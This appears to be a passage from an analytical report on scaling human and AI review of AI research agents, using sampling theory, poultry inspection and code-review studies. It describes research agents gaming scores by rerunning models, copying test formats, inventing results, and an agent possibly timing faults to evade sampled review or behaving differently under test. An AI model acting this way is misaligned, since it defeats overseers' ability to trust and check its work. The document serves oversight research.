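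Tarnbrook's team has no slack, so it has to leave most results unread. Its coverage is 30 out of 300, or 10%.

### Repeated faults and single faults

If reviewers choose results at random and cover a fraction *p* of them, the chance that they pick at least one of *n* results with the same fault is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Suppose Tarnbrook's output doubles every four months and the team stays the same size.

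| | Now | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Results per week | 300 | 2,400 |
| Coverage | 10% | 1.25% |
| Chance of picking a fault that is in one result | 10% | 1.25% |
| Chance of picking a fault that is in 20 results | 88% | 22% |
| Chance of picking a fault that is in one result out of every 15 | 88% | 87% |

The last row hardly changes because a fault that affects one result in 15 grows with output, from 20 results now to 160 after a year. For such a fault, the number of results the team reads matters more than the share it reads. Sampling therefore works well for finding a flaw in a tool that many agents share, but poorly for finding one agent's dangerous mistake.

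These are the chances of picking a faulty result, and the reviewer still has to notice the fault. If she notices 70% of the faults in the results she reviews, the 88% chance falls to 77%.

To keep its coverage at 10%, Tarnbrook would need 48 reviewers after a year, about as many people as METR employs. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made a similar objection when Anthropic announced METR's access. "Employee-level access means employee-level volume," he told Global Security Mag. He expected the six to spend most of their capacity keeping up. In his experience auditing large computer systems, two auditors make real findings in the areas they reach, and the client then assumes too much about the areas they don't. He wants Anthropic to add embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

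### Dodge's sampling plan

A team can also vary its coverage according to what it finds. In 1943, Harold Dodge designed a plan for doing this on production lines. According to Mikami's *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (1956), the plan was meant to keep the percentage of accepted units that were defective down to a chosen low figure.

*A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan in which an inspector examines every unit until she has found *i* good ones in a row. She then examines only a fraction *f* of the units until she finds a defective one, at which point she returns to examining every unit.

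The average share she inspects depends on the defect rate *p*. Let *q* = 1 − *p* be the chance that a unit is good, and let *E*ₖ be the average number of units she must inspect to get *k* good ones in a row. Once she has *k* − 1 in a row, she inspects one more, and with probability *p* it is defective and she has to start again. So

*E*ₖ = *E*ₖ₋₁ + 1 + *pE*ₖ.

Starting from *E*₀ = 0, this gives *Eᵢ* = (1/*qⁱ* − 1)/*p*.

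While sampling, she inspects an average of 1/*p* units before she finds a defective one, and 1/(*fp*) units go past in that time. In a full cycle she therefore inspects *Eᵢ* + 1/*p* units out of *Eᵢ* + 1/(*fp*). The ratio simplifies to

*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*qⁱ*).

If she also corrects every defect she finds, the share of output that remains defective is *p*(1 − *F*). The table applies the plan to Tarnbrook's 300 results a week, with *i* = 100 and *f* = 0.1.

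| Share of results that are faulty | Share inspected | Reviewers needed | Share of output that is faulty and gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 6 | 0% |
| 1% | 23% | 14 | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 27 | 1.09% |
| 3% | 70% | 42 | 0.90% |
| 5% | 95% | 57 | 0.25% |

With these settings, the last column never rises above about 1.1%, because the inspector examines more as quality falls. But Tarnbrook's six reviewers can follow the plan only if there are no faults. At a fault rate of 5%, the company would need 57 reviewers at short notice. During full inspection, the plan also requires that no unit move on until the inspector has passed it. A company without spare reviewers would have to slow its agents down or abandon the plan just when quality was falling.

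### Why research fits the plan badly

The calculation assumes that every item has the same probability of being defective, independent of the others. Statisticians call this condition control, and *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines it this way. Research by AI agents is likely to violate both parts of the assumption. The fault rate may jump when a new model takes over the work, and agents that share a flawed tool will make the same mistake.

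In the worst case, 8.2% of results are faulty and get through, far more than 1.1%. This happens if every result is good while the reviewer inspects everything and every result is faulty while she samples. Full inspection then lasts 100 results, and during sampling she catches the tenth faulty result on average, so nine faulty results get through in every 110. A factory would have to be very unlucky for this to happen, but an agent that could tell when reviewers were reading everything might do it on purpose. Derman and colleagues modified Dodge's plan and worked out limits on defective output that don't assume a stable defect rate, so a company could plan for such cases, though it should expect to inspect more or accept a weaker limit.

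The average also takes time to become reliable. Mayureesawan simulated production lines of different lengths. For lines that had produced at least 2,000 units, the formulas for Dodge's plan were very good approximations at every defect rate tested. Tarnbrook would take nearly seven weeks to produce that many results, and its agents could be running on a different model by then.

An inspector must also be able to judge each unit good or defective. A reviewer can do this for some research faults, such as training data that copy a test, but two competent people may disagree about whether an experiment supports its conclusion. The plan also counts all defects equally, but one wrong result about whether a model is safe to deploy may matter more than a hundred about sycophancy.

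### Poultry inspection

Federal inspectors in American chicken plants must by law examine every carcass, so they can't handle fast production by sampling. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, has instead changed what its inspectors do.

Under the older systems, inspectors along the line look for defects themselves and tell plant employees what to trim or throw away. One of these systems is limited to 35 birds a minute and another to 91. At 35 birds a minute, an inspector has at least 1.7 seconds for each bird, and more if other inspectors share the line.

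In 1997 FSIS began developing a pilot in which plant employees took over the sorting and trimming. It included 20 chicken plants. FSIS's *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014) then created a similar system, the New Poultry Inspection System, in which employees sort, wash and trim the birds before an inspector at the end of the line sees them. FSIS had proposed to replace the older systems for these birds but let plants choose. The limit for young chickens was 140 birds a minute, or 0.43 seconds per bird. Waivers let the 20 pilot plants run at up to 175, and FSIS began to consider waivers for other plants in 2018.

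FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026), a rule proposed in February, would let every chicken plant in the new system run at 175 birds per minute. An inspector would have 0.34 seconds per bird. FSIS argues that this is enough because the plant has already sorted the birds, so they are more likely to pass.

The evidence on safety is mildly reassuring. A peer-reviewed study that FSIS cites used data from 2018 and 2019 to compare plants running above 140 birds a minute under waivers with slower plants without them. Salmonella and recorded food safety violations were not significantly more common at the faster plants. But plants had to meet certain criteria to get a waiver, so the faster plants may already have been better run, and their results may not hold for every plant the new rule would let speed up. Inspectors can't see Salmonella. Much of the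 protection therefore comes from separate tests on samples, which plants with waivers run and share with FSIS.

A union sued FSIS over the waivers, and in 2022 FSIS began to require monthly worker safety data from the plants that had them. The resulting study, finished in January 2025, found no association between faster lines and a higher risk of muscle and joint disorders. The episode reveals little about food safety, but it shows that a faster line can raise concerns that inspectors have no power to address. FSIS says it lacks the legal authority to regulate plant workers' safety.

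According to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026), the proposal affirms the authority of the inspector in charge to slow the line whenever inspectors can't examine each carcass properly or the plant loses control of its process. FSIS also wants to define the maximum line speed as the speed at which an inspector can do the job effectively. In the terms used above, the inspector can reduce λ when it exceeds *c*μ, which the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have no power to do.

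An AI company could also copy the sorting, by having its own staff or monitors check results before an outside reviewer does. The reviewer would then have the same problem as the chicken inspector, because her quick look would be adequate only if the company sorted well. She would have to spend some of her time testing the sorting, perhaps by reading results the company had already rejected or passed.

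### Code review when output doubled

Poultry plants planned their inspectors' workload in advance, but the software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) did not, and its reviewers had to adapt as the work arrived. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before the company merges it into the main code.

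He et al. followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

| | Early figure | Late figure |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 times as many |
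| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This fits the other figures. If there were 3.1 times as many pull requests and 21% of them received a written comment, the number with comments rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. So μ, the amount one person could review with care, seems to have hardly changed. Machines reviewed the extra work, or people approved it quickly.

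The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. They take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that neither measure captures hidden defects or code that becomes harder to maintain.

This is even less reassuring for safety research. Faulty code often fails visibly when someone runs it, and a developer reverts it, but a wrong result about whether a model behaves well may cause no visible failure until people rely on it. Tarnbrook's sycophancy fix, for example, would have counted as merged and never reverted.

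Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on how closely people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written jointly by people and AI were closed without explicit review. These pull requests went through faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little stake in the code than when they came from core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The findings are compatible if people leave more AI-written code unreviewed but look harder at what they do review.

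### How fast the load is growing

The most important assumption in the Tarnbrook example is that output doubles every four months. Nobody has published a count of research results from agents at the leading companies, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how much the company's researchers use agents. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, up 62% from September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, up 105%.

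At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues reported, $2,400 would pay for 25 agents running for 24 hours. OpenAI's agents may well cost more per hour, in which case it would pay for fewer. Spending is also a rough measure of the number of results, since a researcher can spend more by giving the same task to a more expensive model. A rise over one month is not enough to establish a trend.

Human effort is growing more slowly than agent use. OpenAI says the documented time people spent working on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. Agent use by the median researcher grew nearly as much in a single month.

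Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can complete in practice, which is a reason to doubt that the load will keep doubling. By his reading of OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that agents complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts predicted. By contrast, Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

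Even if Naam is right, reviewers could soon have far more to read, because a company can run more agents without making each one more capable. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The company's researchers have to step in on many of the other tasks, and may notice faults when they do. As agents succeed more often, these researchers will have fewer reasons to look closely at the agents' work, and more of the checking will fall to reviewers.

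If output doubled only once a year, Tarnbrook's coverage would fall from 10% to 5% in a year, instead of to 1.25%. The team would then have a 64% chance of picking at least one of 20 results that share a fault. Slower growth would give the company more time to hire reviewers, but the current team of six would still read only 30 results a week.

### Eleven weeks and two new models

Reviewers of whole models face a similar problem, though they have fewer items to review and each takes much longer. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to The Indian Express, one unreleased Anthropic model finished training in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. The last two therefore finished during or close to METR's eleven-week study.

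METR could include the new models because it was still collecting data when they arrived. Its review of Anthropic's August risk report came out on 5 November but could assess only the models that existed on 15 July, 113 days earlier. Readers could not learn from it whether the company's newest models were safe.

If an assessment takes *T* weeks and a new model arrives every *G* weeks, about *T*/*G* models arrive before the assessment ends. Anthropic's three models came roughly five or six weeks apart, so an eleven-week assessment spans about two. If the interval halved, the same assessment would span about four. Rodriguez makes the same point about research that speeds itself up, where there is less time to verify each successive model before it helps build the next.

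The process also took longer than eleven weeks. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic and METR had started it earlier in the year. METR described its supply of information as relatively narrow, so extra reviewers might not have shortened the study much if they all had to wait for the same few Anthropic employees. A team with standing access could avoid some of this delay by looking things up itself.

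Assessing each model may also take longer in future. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. An embedded team could respond by continuously updating one assessment and concentrating on what has changed since the last model. This would save time if successive models were similar, but could mislead the team if a new model differed in a way the old tests didn't cover.

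### Reviewing methods and decisions

A small team could review the research without reading every result. Many results depend on the same few methods, such as a way of generating practice conversations or a program that scores them, and most results never affect anything outside the project. The team could check the methods and the decisions to use a result, and ignore the rest.

Suppose Tarnbrook's 300 weekly results depend on 20 shared methods, and the company changes two of them each week. A reviewer needs two days to check each change. The company also makes ten decisions a week to use a result in its next model or in a safety claim, and each takes a day to check. Together, these checks take 14 days of work a week. Six reviewers have 30 working days a week between them, so they can check every changed method and every decision and still have time to read 16 randomly chosen results, at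 one a day.

This is much better than reading 30 results at random. The sycophancy fix would have come up for review when Tarnbrook decided to put it into the next model, and the reviewer would have opened the practice conversations then. Concurrent review could move that check earlier, to when the agent first chose the format.

The approach depends on the number of methods and decisions growing more slowly than the number of results. If results multiply by eight in a year while methods and decisions stay the same, the team can still cover the methods and decisions. If those also multiply by eight, checking them takes 112 days of work a week, almost four times what the team has. Decisions may grow slowly as long as people make them, because the company's managers also have limited time. That limit disappears if managers let agents decide which results to build on.

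In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents proposed 1,601 methods. Nearly every result had its own method, so reviewing every method would have saved almost no work compared with reviewing every result. But there were only ten behaviours, and a reviewer could have carefully read the top method for each, along with the scoring program that all the agents shared. Faults that inflate scores are also likely to be overrepresented among the top methods, so those are a good place to look for them.

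In the same experiment, a reviewer who looked only at methods and decisions would have missed the most common form of cheating, which was rerunning a model in the hope of a lucky score. A simple count of runs would reveal it, so such a reviewer also needs basic records of how agents carried out the work.

Some faults never lead to a decision that anyone would think to review. Suppose an agent uses a broken test to check whether a model hides its mistakes, and reports that the model doesn't. Staff stop worrying about the problem, and no fix is chosen or added to a model. A reviewer who looks only at the fixes chosen for use would miss the fault, so Tarnbrook should also check decisions to drop a safety concern.

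An agent can also do serious damage during a single run, as in the Hugging Face break-in, and a team that reviewed only the final use of results would be too late to prevent it.

He and colleagues recommend that software companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and monitor which code people no longer look at. Tarnbrook's reviewers do the second by reading 16 random results a week. If they find no faults in 160 results over ten weeks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.9% of results are faulty, provided that they would have noticed any fault and the rate has stayed constant. At 2,400 results a week, that would still allow for about 45 faulty ones every week.

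## Whether AI reviewers can watch AI research

Tarnbrook's six reviewers leave most results unread. The proposal is to have AI systems read every log, experiment and draft as it appears and pass the doubtful ones to people. The main attraction is cost. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) report that their own AI reviewer takes about 24 minutes and $2.41 to review a scientific paper. At that price, Tarnbrook could review its 300 weekly results for about $720. Having people spend a day on each result, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their experts, would cost $360,000.

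An AI reviewer's reliability depends on what it has to judge. A program can verify a formal proof or test code, and a reviewer can rerun many experiments, but neither method can settle whether a result supports the claim that a model is safe.

### Proofs and code that a program can check

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical proofs. A program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones and rejects any that doesn't, however persuasive it looks.

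On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely produced. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors.

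The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The same error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, but Infobae credits outside experts.

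Lean would have rejected an argument that depended on the wrong sign. Without Lean, checking is slow and needs specialists. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

A company's confidence in a proof is a poor substitute for checking it. In February, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. After experts responded, it said at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

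Even when a Lean check succeeds, people must still confirm that the code proves what the paper claims. In September OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The theorem may therefore be sound, but anyone who trusted the written argument because of the code was relying on an argument that Lean had not checked.

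Formal checking can at least keep up with the work. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

Simpler programs can check narrower things almost perfectly. The tool in *sciwrite-lint* (2026) found 67 of 68 broken or fake references planted in papers, with no false alarms. Tarnbrook could run a similar program to search training data for text from the test, but it would have passed the sycophancy agent's data, which copied the test's format and not its text.

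### Experiments that a reviewer can rerun

The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues worked on problems with scores, which makes their results easier to check. For each benchmark, the score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

*c* = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A method that raises a score from 60% to 80% achieves half of the possible improvement, so *c* is 0.5. Each unwanted behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the *c* values, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* values. If a method brought no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its overall score was zero, regardless of the others.

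Tarnbrook's fix would have failed under this rule. Suppose the company had used three sycophancy tests in different formats, and the fix achieved 80% of the possible improvement on one and none on the others. The ordinary average would be 27%, but the geometric mean would be zero. Chen and colleagues found that when agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods did not carry over to other tests.

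A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had trained.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

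That second advantage can be large. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The top score will on average be about 5 points too high. Retesting the winner with a fresh training run removes this bias. Training took only half an hour in this experiment, so an AI reviewer could order such reruns throughout the day.

However, a rerun repeats any fault in the design. Tarnbrook's fix would have done just as well the second time on the same misleading test. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks while agents search for methods, so people would still judge the quality of the tests.

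### Judgments about what a result supports

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions with no metric to optimize. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agent's work.

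The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. They objected to poorly chosen data and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

One of these mistakes would be dangerous in safety research. An agent looked for signals inside a model that would reveal when its data had changed. After a few candidates failed, it concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". A safety researcher would make the same mistake by concluding that a model has no hidden aims after a few searches failed to find any.

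An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper had spotted the problem. It objected that failure with six hand-designed statistics did not establish the conclusion. The AI reviews raised many of the faults that the experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision.

It was much worse at weighing the faults. It usually returned a "weak reject" for work the experts rejected outright, and it listed the decisive problems among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. A separate tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

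Kirgis and colleagues also point out that they can't tell how accurate the AI reviews were. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

The study is small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but newer models might do better. Neither paper argued that a particular model was safe, so the evidence on safety claims is indirect.

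### How often AI reviewers find errors

The newest broad measurement is by Zubeldia and colleagues, from November 2026. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers. Their own reviewer, Skepthical, combines models from three companies with programs that check algebra, recompute numbers and fetch cited papers. It found more errors in astrophysics than any other reviewer. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions scored highest in machine learning, although its lead over Skepthical could be due to chance.

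| | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Citation errors found | 47% | 58% |
| Numerical errors found | 80% | 91% |
| Mathematical errors found | 74% | 91% |
| General errors found | 82% | 84% |
| All errors found | 71% | 81% |
| Share of flags judged false on papers without planted errors | 2.8% | 13% |

Errors that are easy for a person to catch are not always easy for an AI reviewer. In the general category, the mildest errors were slips such as typos, while the middle level included invented evidence and results that did not match the methods. In machine learning, the nine more capable reviewers caught an average of 71% of the mildest errors but only 45% of the middle-level ones, which are more worrying in safety research.

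Detailed instructions also helped a great deal. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found 34% of the machine learning errors with one-sentence instructions and 73% with detailed ones. In astrophysics, it could fetch the cited papers but never did, and it found at most 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical is designed to always fetch them, which probably explains much of its lead on citations in that field. A company that wants an AI reviewer to open the training data should therefore require it to, because access alone may not be enough.

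These errors were artificial. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports Google's test of its own tool on 29 real errors in the equations and proofs of 26 papers. The tool found 26 of the errors (90%), while a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found just over half.

Results are much worse for errors in findings and conclusions. *ProReviewer* (2026) compared systems on 115 papers, each with one such error planted in it. The best system, which used a small model, found 27% of the errors, while one with a model about 50 times as large found only 21%. In some failures, the reviewer had identified the error in its working log but left it out of the final review.

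### False alarms and useful alarms

A reviewer can have a low rate of false flags, like those in the table, and still raise many flags. On the 15 astrophysics papers without planted errors, Skepthical raised 106 flags, and only about three were clearly false. It raised about seven flags per paper because real papers contain many small faults. If Tarnbrook sent its staff every result with a genuine flag, they would receive nearly all of the results.

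False alarms can also be common. The tool in *sciwrite-lint* produced 65 findings per paper when it ran all its checks on real papers. A Claude model reviewed 379 of the top findings and judged 60% false and 14% correct. Most of the false ones came from database searches for cited papers. Zubeldia and colleagues found that Skepthical's mathematics flags were the least reliable. In machine learning, they judged 67% of these flags false, although they used part of Skepthical itself to judge them.

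The AI reviewer therefore has to pick out the serious faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 of Tarnbrook's 300 weekly results contain a serious fault. The AI reviewer passes on 75% of these and 10% of the sound results, about 40 results in all, 11 of them faulty. Six people who together can read 30 of the 40 would find eight or nine faulty results a week, if they recognise every fault they see. If they read 30 of the 300 at random instead, they would find one or two.

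This is a large gain, but human coverage is still limited. When output reaches 2,400 results a week, the AI reviewer passes about 320 to the six people. They still read 30 and find eight or nine faulty results, but the week's output now contains 120.

### Errors that two reviewers both miss

Tarnbrook could add a second AI reviewer to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same errors.

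Let *X* be 1 if the first reviewer misses an error and 0 if it finds it, and let *Y* be the same for the second. Each misses a share *p* of errors, so the average of *X* is *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the same holds for *Y*. The product *XY* is 1 only when both miss, so the covariance of *X* and *Y* is *P*(both miss) − *p*². The correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by the variance, which gives

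*P*(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. That share is 4% when their misses are independent and 12% when the correlation is 0.5.

Adding more reviewers may help very little. Suppose the correlation of 0.5 arises because one error in nine is invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses 10% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all errors, and any two together miss 12%.

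| Number of reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 11.1% |

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) states the general worry in its title. Zubeldia and colleagues measured this similarity in six systems that review research, and found correlations from 0.2 to 0.54 on the astrophysics errors. The correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions was 0.27. By the same reasoning, adjusted for their different miss rates, the two together would miss about 17% of errors. Skepthical alone misses 29%, so a second reviewer is well worth having, but the two would miss only 11% if their misses were independent.

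On citations and numbers, Skepthical and Claude Code had a correlation of about 0.04. Skepthical fetched the papers, while Claude Code wrote its own programs to test the figures. This suggests that reviewers with different methods can complement each other even when they share some models. Part of the overall correlation may also come from errors that are hard for any reviewer to catch, rather than from similar training.

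Similarity between the reviewer and the author matters even more. An agent that notices an error in its own work can correct it, so the errors that reach the reviewer are mostly ones the agent missed. Suppose an agent and a reviewer each miss 20% of errors, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Both then miss 12% of errors, so the reviewer misses 60% (0.12/0.20) of the errors the agent missed. A test that wasn't limited to those errors would put the reviewer's miss rate at only 20%.

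In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, the monitor that approved their code, and the reviewer that confirmed suspected cheating. The 39 confirmed cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how many more a different reviewer would have found. But a model can find serious faults in work by models from its own family. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, five subagents' reports contained invented or misrepresented results, and the agent in charge, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five.

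### Behaviour under test and written reasoning

Apollo Research has warned that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, so an AI reviewer could read the results of a safety experiment accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. The reviewer might also be more careful when it suspects that someone is measuring its performance.

Besides reading records of ordinary work, reviewers can measure how often models recognise tests. When Chen and colleagues used an agent to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they rejected any method that made the model more aware of tests. Kirgis and colleagues instead told their agents about the evaluation, partly because hiding it from capable models is becoming infeasible. That is reasonable for testing what an agent can do at its best, but less so for testing how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. Records of ordinary work are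 also weak evidence about rare behaviour, which may not appear in them. This objection therefore limits the safety claims that any reviewer, human or AI, can support.

The other objection concerns the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Chen and colleagues used a monitor that read this reasoning, and some of it was frank. One agent described rerunning an unchanged model as "just a lottery". If written reasoning becomes a less reliable record of why a model acts, reviewers will lose some of their clearest evidence.

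The logs and training data would still show reruns and copied formats, whatever the model writes about them. This is weaker evidence of intent, because a copied format might be an honest mistake. A reviewer can reject the result without knowing the intent, but she needs to know it to decide whether to trust the agent with other work. Chen and colleagues also propose training research agents to make their reasoning and outputs more revealing, but they have not yet tried this.

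### Who supplies and checks the reviewing model

A company's own model is the easiest choice for reviewing its research, since no secrets have to leave the company. But the model may share the research agents' blind spots. The company also controls the model and can rewrite its instructions, whereas a bank examiner can resist pressure from the bank. Claude Code's results show how much difference instructions can make, so an embedded evaluator should at least be able to read the reviewing model's instructions, and preferably write them.

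A competitor's model might make more varied errors, but the company would have to send it confidential research. The evaluators could avoid this problem by running an open model, which anyone can download, on computers inside the company. The two small open reviewers that Zubeldia and colleagues tested found less than 3% of the errors. A larger open model might do much better, but the evaluators would need to test it before relying on it.

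Embedded reviewers could test any reviewing model by planting faults in copies of real results, without telling the company's staff which copies they had altered. If the model found 40 of 50 faults, its true detection rate for such faults would probably lie between about 67% and 89%. The reviewers should repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change. In the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues, three leading models given the same short instructions differed by about 50 percentage points.

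Six people could manage this work because one reviewing model uses the same method for thousands of decisions. They should also read a random sample of the results it passed, since real faults may differ from planted ones. People should write at least some of the planted faults, because AI reviewers may miss the kinds of fault that AI systems wouldn't think to plant. Zubeldia and colleagues used AI models both to plant errors and to judge whether reviewers had found them, with a human check of the detection verdicts on only one paper.
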